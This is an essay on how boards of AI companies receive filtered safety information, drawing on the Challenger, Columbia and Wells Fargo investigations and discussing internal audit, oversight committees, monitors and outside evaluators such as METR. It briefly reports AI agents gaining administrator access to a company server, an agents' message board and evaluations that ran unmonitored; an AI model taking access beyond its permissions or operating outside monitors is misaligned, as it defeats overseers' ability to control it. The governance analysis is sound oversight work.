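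Two of these investigations concern NASA's space shuttles. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* covers the launch of Challenger in January 1986, when hot gas escaped past rubber seals, called O-rings, in one of the booster rockets and the shuttle broke apart. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) examined the loss of Columbia, which a piece of insulating foam had struck during launch. Officials rather than directors made NASA's decisions, but they too relied on what others told them. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), by four of the bank's directors with the help of a law firm, examines how pressure to sell led employees to open accounts without customers' permission.

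### What gets on the agenda

The evening before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center challenged the recommendation on a conference call, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it after a private discussion.

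Soon after the call ended at about 11:15 p.m., two of the Marshall managers, Lawrence Mulloy and Stanley Reinartz, telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle program. They told him that rough seas might keep ships from recovering the boosters promptly and that NASA could lose some parachutes as a result, but they did not mention the O-rings.

Mulloy later called the seals "clearly a Level III issue that had been resolved", meaning a matter for his own level of management. The launch rules required him to discuss the weather at sea, but they set no minimum temperature for the seals. So Aldrich heard about the parachutes but not about a risk to the crew, and Mulloy could believe he had followed the procedure.

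An AI company could make the same mistake with the model whose safeguards fail in one uncommon language. If its safety framework classes language coverage as a product issue, the executives can fix part of the problem, mark it as closed and leave it off the agenda. The directors would then approve the release without deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. They could guard against this by asking for a list of the safety concerns that staff have closed since the last meeting and who closed each one.

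### Which options the directors see

Directors rarely get to choose between plans. In *What do Boards Really Do?* (2011 working paper, published in 2013), Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach analyzed the board minutes of companies in which the Israeli government held a large stake. The boards were presented with only one option on 99% of the issues they discussed.

A board asked only to approve or reject a single option can make a worse decision even when the directors judge that option correctly. Suppose they think a full release of a model would bring benefits worth 10 and expected harm worth 6, while cancelling the release would bring neither. They will approve the release, for a net gain of 4. Releasing the model only to vetted customers would have brought benefits worth 7 and expected harm worth 1, for a net gain of 6, but the directors cannot choose this option if nobody proposes it.

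The wording of the question can also change the decision. Suppose the evidence leaves the directors 60% confident that a model is safe. They will refuse the release if the executives ask them to approve it only if they are 90% sure the model is safe, but they will let it go ahead if the executives ask them to stop it only if they are 90% sure the model is dangerous.

Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, testified that his company normally had to show that it was ready to fly. On the night before the Challenger launch, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and the company couldn't. The Columbia investigators found the same reversal. Their account, carried by Spaceflight Now, describes three separate requests for images of the shuttle in orbit. Managers refused to get the images, so the engineers had to prove that the wing was damaged without being able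 to look at it.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can approve safety decisions and halt a release, but outsiders cannot tell whether executives ask it to approve a decision or to consider halting a release.

### How raw results become a summary

During Columbia's flight, engineers estimated the damage from the foam with a computer model called Crater. They presented their analysis on slides, and wrote in the title of one that the test data indicated "conservatism". A busy reader could take this to mean that the real damage would be less than predicted. According to Edward Tufte, a Yale expert on presenting information who analysed the slide for the investigators, the title actually referred to the choice of test models.

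The last line of the slide gave the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 cubic inches in the tests. So the engineers were relying on tests of pieces 640 times smaller than the one they thought had hit the shuttle. Later analysis put the ratio at about 400. Tufte suggested that the engineers should have stated in the title that the models were irrelevant. He also counted five uses of "significant" or "significantly", with meanings that ranged from a detectable effect to damage that would kill everyone aboard.

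During the space shuttle Columbia's final mission, the engineers' briefing on the foam strike took 40 minutes even after they had shortened it, but the managers in charge of the mission heard it as a three-minute discussion topic. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought that a senior manager could easily have read the engineers' slide without realising that it described a life-threatening situation. A clearer slide might not have been enough, because the leader of the managers' meetings was already rushing to conclude that the foam was no danger to the flight.

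A summary of AI evaluations can just as easily leave out the difference between test conditions and real use. Evaluators might test a model's safeguards in conversations of 20 messages, although customers will run it as an agent for thousands of steps. A summary that said "the safeguards held in testing" would be true, but the two lengths might appear only in a table at the back of the report.

Averages also lose information, as in the earlier example where an overall score of 98% hid the failure in one language. It would help to report the worst result for any language, country or type of use next to every average.

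A wrong label can do as much damage as a misleading title. NASA had classed the joint that failed on Challenger as "Criticality 1" since 1982, meaning it had no backup and its failure could destroy the shuttle. But most problem reports from Thiokol and Marshall marked it "1R", the code for parts with a backup. The Rogers Commission concluded that this error left key managers unable to make an informed decision. In an AI company, a status such as "mitigated" could mislead directors in the same way if nobody has tested the fix.

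### What stays in the appendix

Wells Fargo's audit committee had received papers that mentioned sales misconduct since at least 2002. The mentions were in two parts of a quarterly package, one of them a report of 50 to 150 pages. The bank grouped sales misconduct there with other internal matters, such as embezzlement and false expense claims. From 2013 the package began with a list of highlights, which never included sales misconduct. Most packages since 2005 also had an executive overview, but only two of these overviews mentioned the subject.

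At two minutes a page, a 150-page report takes five hours to read, and this one was only part of one committee's papers. A part-time director would probably have relied on the overview. The consulting firm McKinsey also gave the directors a 402-page report on risk management in 2013. It recommended that the bank manage the risks associated with sales, but did not describe the actual problems.

Putting a test result in an appendix can protect executives more than it informs directors. If the model causes harm after release, the executives can say that the directors had the result all along. So it may be a mistake to let executives who want the launch decide what goes on the first page of a risk report. The evaluators who ran the tests could write that page, or at least add the one result they most want directors to see.

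### A figure that the directors had asked for

In May 2015, Los Angeles sued Wells Fargo over its sales practices. Enrique Hernandez, who chaired the board's Risk Committee, asked for a presentation. After seeing a draft, the chief executive, John Stumpf, told staff to add the number of employees the bank had dismissed for sales misconduct.

The next draft included a figure of about 1% of employees in the branch network. A lawyer questioned the basis for it, and it was removed during a call between the legal team and the retail business. Every participant the investigators interviewed said they did not remember discussing it. Emails suggest that Claudia Russ Anderson, the retail business's risk officer, argued that the number was unreliable, with support from Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the business. The bank's head of internal investigations had defended the data. He had counted 1,229 dismissals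 and resignations over sales misconduct in 2013 and 1,293 in 2014.

At the meeting, the committee heard instead that one investigation had led to 230 dismissals. This was true. But the investigation had begun in Southern California and had used a cutoff of 50 improper changes to customers' phone numbers in three months to identify suspects. The number was about 9% of the total for the two years:

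230 / (1,229 + 1,293) ≈ 9%.

Directors left the meeting believing that the bank had dismissed 200 to 300 people in total and that the problem was largely confined to Southern California. The committee that set executives' pay still believed this in February 2016, when it accepted Stumpf's recommendation to treat Tolstedt like her colleagues. Accurate annual figures reached the audit committee in May. The directors learned only in September, from a settlement with a regulator, that the bank had dismissed about 5,300 people over roughly five years.

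The four directors who led the investigation were judging their own board. One of them was Hernandez, the most persistent questioner in the account. *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) notes that they released the report two weeks before a shareholder meeting, and that ISS, which advises investors on how to vote, had recommended voting against all four. The article calls such reports nominally "independent" but "in-house". *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers* (Bloxham, 2017) argues that the report failed even to identify the root causes of the scandal. Tolstedt, on her lawyers' advice, did not give the investigators her side.

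Still, the directors admitted they should have demanded more detailed plans from management and pushed harder for Tolstedt's removal. The gap between 230 and 2,522 comes from the bank's own records and doesn't depend on who deserves more of the blame.

A similar substitution would be easy in an AI company. Directors might ask how many ways around the safeguards the testers found, and receive a count that covers only the final round of testing, or only the findings above some level of severity. When a board asks for a total, it should also ask what the count leaves out.

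### When the papers arrive

Thiokol faxed its charts to NASA just before the conference call, about 13 hours before the planned launch. Mulloy argued against the warning partly because it came so late, objecting that the engineers were proposing a new launch rule "on the eve of launch", after 24 successful flights without one.

Delay can also be accidental. In April 2014, Wells Fargo's Risk Committee wanted Tolstedt to explain whether pressure from sales goals caused bad behavior, but her talk came off the agenda because she had jury duty. Other executives answered questions about sales practices in the meantime, but the Wells Fargo report records no talk by Tolstedt until a year later.

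Directors who receive a risk report the night before a launch must either approve the launch without reading the report properly or cause a delay that customers and the press may notice. The pressure is greater if the company has already announced the date. A simple defence is to require a review period of, say, five working days that starts when the directors have the complete report. A late report would then postpone the launch instead of shortening the reading time. The SSC may already have something like this power in practice, since its chair says its requests for more information have often delayed a model.

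### Who may attend

Nobody invited NASA's safety staff to the call about the O-rings. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, had recommended that the center's director and its head of engineering take part, but Reinartz did not recall passing the recommendation on to them. At Thiokol, the engineers argued against the launch until four managers, including Lund, took over the discussion. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer in the room, testified that a more senior manager told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat".

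When the call resumed, Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed with the new recommendation. Nobody spoke, though Boisjoly and a colleague had objected strongly during the break. The Columbia investigators likewise found that people at the managers' meetings felt pressure to keep quiet about anything outside their specialty.

It may not be enough for an evaluator to attend the meeting that approves a release. An evaluator whose boss has just recommended the launch is unlikely to speak up when a director asks whether anyone objects. The director would probably learn more by asking the evaluator which result worried them most and whether they would have written the summary differently.

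### Confidential and privileged material

In the United States, legal privilege usually lets a company withhold its confidential discussions with its lawyers from an opponent in court. The board acts for the company, so privilege is not normally a good reason to keep a document from the directors. Privilege may still affect what directors read, because executives who fear a lawsuit may write less down or ask lawyers to edit board papers.

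The deletion at Wells Fargo began when a lawyer asked about a presentation that a lawsuit had prompted. The lawyer may have wanted only an accurate number, and the report shows no intention to hide it. But the report found that the bank's lawyers focused on individual cases and failed to consider whether there was a pattern. OpenAI's lawyers must now defend the company against California's lawsuit over its handling of safety. If executives replaced written accounts of incidents with spoken briefings, the directors would have no written record to compare with later accounts.

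Secrecy for security reasons is easier to justify. The full results of a biology evaluation might help someone build a weapon, and each extra copy makes a leak more likely. Most directors need to know how far the model got, but not the steps it gave. One director with access to the full results could check whether the summary is fair and tell the others. It is not publicly known whether any AI company has withheld a safety finding from its board for either reason.

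### How often directors push back

Directors can correct some of these problems by asking questions, and the Israeli minutes show how often they do. The NBER's digest of the study, *What Do Boards Really Do?*, describes a sample of 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings at nine companies from 2007 to 2009. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach's own summary, which has the same title, gives the number of companies as eleven.

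According to the working paper, boards asked for further information or an update on 8% of issues, took an initiative on 8.1% and disagreed with the chief executive 3.3% of the time. They did at least one of these things in 63% of meetings, but they let most individual items through without asking for more. If a problem in the board papers were as likely as any other item to prompt a request for more information, the chance would be about one in twelve. It would presumably be lower for a problem in an appendix.

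The low rate of disagreement is harder to interpret because the minutes would not show whether chief executives had dropped proposals they expected the board to reject, or had settled objections by telephone beforehand. The companies were also partly state-owned, so their boards may have behaved differently from those of private technology companies.

Replacing insiders with independent directors does not necessarily help. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) used changes in US rules that forced some companies to add outside directors. They found that the new directors improved a company's performance when information about it was easy to get, and worsened it when information was hard to get. Information about a frontier model's risks is very hard to get by this standard. The study measured financial performance, not safety, so it only suggests that independence may help little if a board cannot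 get the information it needs.

### Somebody has to choose

Most of the people who filtered information in these cases did so innocently, because there was too much to pass on. Mulloy pointed out that his level of management dealt with many problems it never passed on to Aldrich. By 2003, NASA's list of critical items included 4,222 whose failure could destroy the shuttle, and the agency had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. Nobody could have discussed them all before each flight. The Columbia investigators complained that there was too much in the system to manage.

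Before 1983, NASA's project managers had to report problems with flight-critical hardware to the level above, which Aldrich later ran. NASA then sharply reduced the requirement, and the safety director who proposed the change said it was meant to streamline reporting. In 1984 and 1985, Marshall sent none of its monthly problem reports to the managers at that level.

In July 1985, project managers gave a reassuring summary to Jesse Moore, the top official responsible for shuttle flights, telling him that a higher leak-test pressure would reduce damage to the O-rings. The higher pressure was in fact a likely cause of the damage, because it blew holes in the protective putty. The Rogers Commission concluded that the briefing had misled Moore but that nobody had intended to deceive him. Even at Wells Fargo, the directors thought that Tolstedt and her risk officer probably withheld the figures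 because they wanted to fix the problem in their own way, not because they wanted the misconduct to continue.

A board can't tell from a summary whether an executive left out a finding because it seemed minor or because it was awkward. Boards therefore need a few rules about what they receive that don't depend on the executive's judgment. NASA had imposed a launch constraint because of O-ring damage, and Mulloy, who managed the booster project, waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger's last one. Moore and Aldrich, who were more senior, didn't know about the constraint or the waivers. The Rogers Commission found that no system required every level of management to consider such waivers. An AI company could similarly require that directors receive every exception to the safety framework and every unresolved objection from an evaluator, however minor the executives think it is,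 and let executives summarize the rest.

### Do these cases apply to AI companies?

Investigators studied these cases because they ended badly, which makes the omissions look more decisive than they may have been. Starting with the tenth shuttle mission, more than half of the flights had O-ring damage or gas leaking past the O-rings, and all the flights before Challenger's last returned safely. Anyone who read the papers for those earlier flights would have found similar gaps. After the accident, the launch director testified that he would have stopped the Challenger launch if he had known about the 53°F recommendation. He may well have been right, but he already knew the outcome when he testified.

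The facts that Wells Fargo's directors lacked were also simpler than those in a risk report. Any director can see the difference between 230 dismissals and 2,522, but a director who receives the complete results of a cyber evaluation may still not know what they mean. A fuller summary would therefore help an AI company's board less than it would have helped the bank's.

The Columbia shuttle accident is probably the closest match. Engineers used a tool far outside the range in which anyone had tested it, and the people above them did not notice. AI evaluators face this problem with every new model, because they have to predict how a system will behave before it is widely used.

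When NASA's managers asked Boisjoly, one of the Challenger engineers, to quantify his concern about the cold, he said that he couldn't. He had been trying to get more data since October. A safety researcher who thinks that a new model is behaving strangely may be in the same position a week before its release, with a few odd transcripts and no number to put in the summary. If the company reports only measured results to its directors, they will not hear about the concern.

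## Can a board have its own investigators inside the company?

Many large companies have an internal audit unit, so their directors don't have to depend on management's summaries. Its staff can examine the records behind a summary and tell the board what they find. A frontier AI company could set up such a unit too, but there is almost no public evidence about how well it would work there. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) gained a director who is an expert on AI risk in September 2026, but critics could find no sign that the committee had any investigators.

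### The three lines model

Companies often divide risk management among three groups, known as lines. At an AI company, the first line would be the teams that build and sell the models, and they would be responsible for the risks they create. The second line would be specialists in areas such as risk and security, who help those teams but also monitor and challenge them. The third line, internal audit, checks whether risk management works. It reports to the board, usually through the audit committee.

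Schuett (2024) writes in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that most listed companies use this model and that it is especially popular in finance. People also use "internal audit" more loosely for any check a company makes on itself, such as one research team testing another's model. Even when such a check is excellent, its results go to management unless someone arranges otherwise.

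Suppose a company's head of risk tells the directors that a new model is low-risk. The head of internal audit would tell them how far to trust that statement, and might point out that the evaluators tested the model only in English. The directors need both reports, and somebody has to combine them. Schuett warns that a board can get tired of uncoordinated reports and still miss something important. For example, directors might believe that a safety framework is effective without knowing that staff never implemented part of it.

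### Why an AI company might need internal auditors

Schuett's best argument is that auditors could check how a company decides whether to pause. When he wrote, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all promised to pause development or release if their safeguards were inadequate. A pause is very expensive, so the people who would have to order one have a strong reason to decide that the safeguards are good enough. Auditors could attend the meetings, interview staff and read the documents to find out whether anyone had seriously considered pausing. They could also examine how the company chooses its tests, because the results won't reveal a capability that nobody tested for.

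Schuett uses Sam Altman's dismissal to show how much a board's lack of information can matter, but he says it is hard to know what internal audit would have changed. Internal audit could probably have settled the dispute over GPT-4, since an auditor with access to the Deployment Safety Board's records could have told the directors which enhancements that board had approved. It would have helped less with the complaint that Altman set executives against one another.

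The evidence that internal audit works comes from other industries. Schuett cites studies that associate it with stronger controls, better fraud prevention and better financial performance. Well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors, so these associations don't show that the auditors caused these results.

Schuett found no public evidence that any frontier AI developer had an internal audit unit. That may have changed, since Anthropic took a step towards selling its shares to the public by filing its *Form S-1* (2026) on October 26, and internal audit is standard at listed companies.

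### What the auditors would examine

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes the practical choices. Auditors can examine the model, the systems around it, or how people make decisions about it.

| What auditors examine | Example of a question | How soon the answer goes out of date | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Do the evaluations detect dangerous cyber skills? | Quickly, as people find new ways around safeguards | Needs scarce specialists and can hold up a release |
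| The surrounding systems | Do monitors raise alerts that staff act on? | More slowly | Does not show how dangerous the model is |
| Governance | Did the right people approve the release, with the right information? | Slowest | Can look sound while the technical safeguards fail |

Governance audits are the cheapest, so a company may be tempted to do only those. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that attackers broke into in 2017. Equifax had documented its risks and written policies for handling incidents, but it had not patched known vulnerabilities.

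The auditors' conclusions also depend on what they can see. They can judge whether a safeguard is well designed from organisation charts and written procedures, but to find out whether it works, they need interviews, incident records and often technical logs. Audits at Boeing after problems with the 737 MAX found that staff had systematically failed to follow documented procedures. Auditors who lack the evidence for a firm conclusion are supposed to say they can give only "limited assurance", and a director should look for that phrase.

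Internal auditors should be able to talk to anyone in the company, but outside assessors may not have that freedom. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes one assessor that has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance.

### More people holding secrets

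Wide access creates a security risk. Each person who can reach a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, is another person a spy could target. Gomez and colleagues suggest giving auditors access for a limited time, in a secure room, while someone monitors the session. The head of internal audit could also be the only auditor who sees the most sensitive material.

A company can also cite secrecy as a reason to remove an investigator. OpenAI dismissed three safety employees around the start of October 2026, two of whom had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face attack. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The employees said this was a pretext for punishing people who spoke out about safety or worked with outside researchers. Outsiders can't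 tell who is right. A board can make such a dispute less likely for its own auditors by requiring that the directors approve any decision to dismiss an auditor or withdraw their access.

### Who does the work, and how often

Auditors on the company's staff get to know its systems and can keep sensitive material inside the company, but outsiders may see this as the company checking itself. An outside firm seems more independent and can start sooner. However, it knows less about the company's technology, and it may be selling consulting services to the executives it audits.

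Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of internal audit who brings in outside specialists. A company can also change the mix over time. Monzo, a British bank, relied entirely on outside auditors in 2018 and had moved most of the work in-house by 2024.

Few people understand both auditing and frontier AI. Schuett suggests training some auditors in AI and some AI governance experts in auditing. A company could partly avoid the shortage by starting with monitoring, access controls and incident response, where experienced IT auditors already have most of the skills they need. Safety researchers who move into the audit team should not check safeguards they recently helped design.

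Auditors typically review high-risk areas once a year, which is slow for an AI company. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. If a safeguard fails at a random time between annual audits, the auditors will discover it six months later on average. By then the company may have released one or two more major models.

Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, which would have been too slow in July 2026, when OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations two days after finding the break-in on its server. Such a review protects people only if the company keeps the risky activity paused until the auditors finish.

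Auditors can also delay a release. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of its methods. Correcting them could have taken weeks or months more, a delay that would have been worthwhile if the flaws were serious. Auditors' interviews and document requests also take up safety staff's time, so a badly planned audit can reduce how much safety work gets done.

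### How an auditor would check one claim

OpenAI now requires a monitor to run whenever its most capable models use tools. If executives told the directors that a monitor ran during every evaluation of those models last quarter, the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) could ask someone to check.

The auditor first has to decide what would make the claim true. An executive might count an evaluation as monitored even if the monitor started an hour late or nobody received its alerts. The auditor could be stricter and require that the monitor run from start to finish and that its alerts reach someone who can stop the evaluation.

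The auditor needs a complete list of evaluations. The evaluation team could supply one, but it might leave out runs it forgot or considered informal experiments. It is safer to build the list from records kept for another purpose, such as the log of which computers each job used. These should be records that AI agents can't alter, since OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's servers.

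Suppose the computer records show 1,000 evaluations. The team's own list has 960, and there are complete monitoring logs for 950 of those and for none of the others. Going by the team's list, coverage is

950 / 960 ≈ 99%.

Based on the computer records, the figure is 950 / 1,000 = 95%. An auditor who randomly sampled the team's list would never find the 40 missing evaluations, however large the sample.

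The auditor would next look at the 50 evaluations without complete monitoring. A gap of a few minutes in a test of an old model may not matter, but if a cyber evaluation ran unmonitored for a week, the directors should hear who knew about it and whether anyone had approved an exception.

The auditor also needs to check that the monitor works, and could do this by putting a harmless imitation of forbidden behavior into a test run without warning the staff who respond to alerts. The test needs to cover what the staff do as well as whether an alert appears. OpenAI's security tool raised an alert on June 27, and the staff who received it let the evaluation continue.

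Finally, the auditor reports to the directors. In the sample report by Gomez and colleagues, each finding comes with a risk rating, a recommendation, management's response and the name of the person responsible for the fix. In their invented example, a company deletes conversation logs before investigators can use them. That would also prevent this check, because an auditor can't match deleted logs. The auditor should test again after the deadline for the fix.

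Most of this work involves job times and log entries, so the auditor would rarely need to see anything dangerous. A program could do the matching every night, although somebody would have to check the program.

An auditor who checked only whether staff had followed the rules could still have missed the problem before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's monitors did not run on the evaluations that led to the attack, but there is no public indication that any rule required them to. The directors should therefore also ask the auditor whether the rules cover the most dangerous evaluations.

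### A chief risk officer with a line to the board

A chief risk officer is the senior executive responsible for managing risk across a company. The officer usually reports to the chief executive but could also report to the board. They would be involved in current decisions and could object the week before a launch, whereas an auditor might not review the launch until months later.

A chief risk officer has the disadvantage of helping to run the system that the directors want assessed. The officer's usefulness to the board also depends on whom the officer reports to. At Wells Fargo, emails suggest that the risk officer for the retail business argued for removing figures on employee dismissals from a presentation to the directors.

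Management can also reorganise a risk team, and outsiders still don't know how much of OpenAI's Preparedness team remains. A board could require management to get its consent before reorganising the team or dismissing the chief risk officer. Schuett also did not find a chief risk officer at any frontier developer, so his account includes no AI company's experience with the role.

### A team that attacks the safety case

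A company can also assign some of its researchers to look for flaws in its safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough. Schuett reports that Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team has an explicit mandate to show by experiment how the company's methods for controlling its models could fail. In 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models and an internal stress-testing team's review of that report. METR, an outside organization, also reviewed the report.

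A team like this can judge whether a test procedure is good, which an auditor may not be able to do. Evaluators might follow a bad procedure perfectly, and it may take a researcher who knows the models well to notice the problem. Anthropic's team resembles the adviser Che and Kartik recommend, who shares the decision maker's goals but doubts the conclusion.

Publishing the review lets directors read it without relying on an executive's summary. But publication doesn't show who sets the reviewers' pay, or whether directors saw the review before they had to decide. The review also covers only one pilot report, so it is weak evidence about what happens when reviewers object to an important launch.

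A board could require the team to send its review straight to the directors, unedited by the people who wrote the safety case. It could also ask the reviewers what result would have made them reject the case. If they can't think of one, their approval should give the directors little reassurance.

### Does the SSC have its own staff?

Auditors, risk officers and internal reviewers all work for the company in some sense. A board committee can get more independence by hiring its own people and controlling their budget. Two or three investigators could read the full test results for the SSC, follow up on concerns that managers have closed, and check claims like the one about monitoring.

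In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the OpenAI Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, though it had hired people for its charitable work. Asked in the Musk trial whether the nonprofit had its own safety researchers, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the commercial company is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Given the question, he may not have meant to describe the job of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). But if the committee relies on the commercial company to ensure safety, it needs some way to check that the company does so.

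The Foundation can afford to hire investigators. Not For Private Gain puts the Foundation's stake in the company at close to $200 billion, and in March the Foundation announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. Ten investigators at a total cost of $1 million each would use 1% of that $1 billion.

The SSC could also ask for some of the staff that the commercial company has to supply. Borrowed staff would already know OpenAI's systems, but they might hesitate to criticise managers they expect to work for again. The SSC could reduce this problem by borrowing people for several years and setting their pay during that time. Even investigators whom the SSC hires itself could end up filtering what the directors learn, so the directors should sometimes read the original evidence and talk to the evaluators.

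OpenAI's first annual report on progress towards its mission, due around late October 2026, a year after the restructuring, would be a natural place to disclose the SSC's resources. Not For Private Gain asked for specific figures on the committee's funding and staff, and for details of its access to OpenAI's technology. There has been no prominent news since September of the SSC hiring staff or of OpenAI publishing the report, though either could have happened quietly.

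### What an expert director can add

Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and the SSC in September 2026. From 2017 to 2021 he led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. The Foundation says he will also be a non-voting observer on the commercial company's board.

According to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), an assessment by critics, his appointment satisfied the requirement for a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. That made two such directors out of 11. The critics suspect that OpenAI timed the appointment for publicity after the Hugging Face attack. Even if they are right, he could still be a good overseer.

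In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of catastrophe at about 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, but warned that these estimates were subjective. A director with these views is unlikely to accept "we found no evidence of danger" without asking how thoroughly anyone looked, and he understands the methods well enough to judge the answer.

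His expertise doesn't give him more time or information. He is a part-time director, and he remains an adviser to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates frontier models. As an adviser, he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This avoids a conflict of interest, but it also means his government work shouldn't give the SSC another source of test results.

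The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board consists of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan should know a lot about deciding whether a product is safe enough to sell. But neither man is an AI researcher, so they probably need someone independent to explain technical disputes more than directors who are AI researchers would.

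One risk of having an expert on the committee is that the other directors may simply adopt the expert's opinion. The SSC has two members who know machine learning well, Christiano and the committee's chair, Zico Kolter. If each reads the evidence and writes down their conclusions before the two discuss it, the other members will get two opinions and can ask about any differences.

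## What do outside evaluators add, and who hears their findings?

An expert director such as Christiano can ask better questions about a risk report, but the answers still come from the company. Outside evaluators can examine some of the evidence themselves. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began taking on embedded evaluators, outside assessors who get continuing access to a company's internal systems, documents or staff. Most of these arrangements seem designed to inform the public or the company's own researchers. Only one, between OpenAI and the research lab Transluce, is publicly known to promise the full findings to a committee of directors.

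### Four kinds of outside check

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw a model only shortly before its release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that outside laboratories got early versions of GPT-5 and some of the company's own test results. Those working on biology and cybersecurity also got versions with fewer safeguards, and several groups could read the model's chain of thought. Outside testers can find capabilities that the company's own tests missed. For example, a virologist who tries her own scenarios may get dangerous help that standard exam questions would not have drawn out.

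Outside evaluators learn much less about what happens inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, whose causes arose much earlier in development. Such a test also can't show whether the company's monitors cover every place where staff use the model. Apollo wanted to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in this conclusion. But the internal model behind most of the attack was not meant for release, so testing only before release would not have covered it.

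An evaluator who reviews a company's methods or its risk report checks the reasoning as well as the results. In 2025, OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous someone could make gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain. Few outside laboratories could have repeated its experiments, so OpenAI asked outsiders to criticise them. It changed the experiments in response, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. A director could learn a lot from the rejected recommendations. A reviewer can notice that a test was too weak to support a conclusion, but will probably miss a bad result that the company does not share.

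People who investigate an incident start from a known failure, so they can check the company's account of it against logs and transcripts, but their work doesn't cover incidents that nobody has noticed. Checking the account also takes time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack at first had two days at OpenAI, and six in total after two more invitations. Reading 70,000 messages and files at one a minute would take about 1,170 hours, and three people working eight hours a day for six days have 144. They may have done more elsewhere, but the limited time probably explains why they left so much of the reading to AI agents.

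Embedded evaluators have the best chance of finding problems that no test of a finished model would reveal. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing agents, and found several new vulnerabilities of this kind. An evaluator inside OpenAI in May 2026 might have heard about the agents' message board and asked what it was for, but only with access to the team that had seen it.

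### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR had reviewed Anthropic's work for about a year before it began working inside the company. In its first review, which covered Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage, METR (2025) received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It read the unredacted text and assessed the redactions, including how much Anthropic had removed and whether its stated reasons were good. This assessment gives some protection to readers who can't see what was removed.

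Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR examined that claim, and its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what Anthropic gave METR: five passages missing from the public version of the report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

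METR published two versions of this review and at first recommended the original, which covered the report as METR had received it. The updated version accounted for changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report. METR (2026) promised another update if the final text differed in a way that affected its opinions, and it listed the differences between the two versions of the review in an appendix.

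An exchange like this can improve a risk report but also remove signs of disagreement. Directors who read only the corrected report would not know what the reviewer objected to or whether the company found the mistake itself, so they should ask for the original review as well.

A later disagreement was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In August, the company told the public that the speedup was real, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same report. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more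 informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's sentence was true, and Anthropic had reason to be cautious because it believed the estimate was probably too high. But the sentence would also have been true of a factor of 1.2, and a board would plan differently for 1.2 than for 1.97. METR could not have told readers how close the estimate was without access to the private report.

METR could show little of its evidence in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic let it share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered to its findings, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Researchers at both organizations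 agreed that much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

Early in 2026, METR ran a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks from AI agents used inside those companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) made the equivalent statement that, with any exceptions noted in the text, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. Two cases are too few to show a trend, but evaluators who get closer to a company's secrets will naturally find more that they can't publish. Greater access may therefore improve an evaluator's conclusions while making them harder for the public to check.

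### The September pledges and METR's terms at Anthropic

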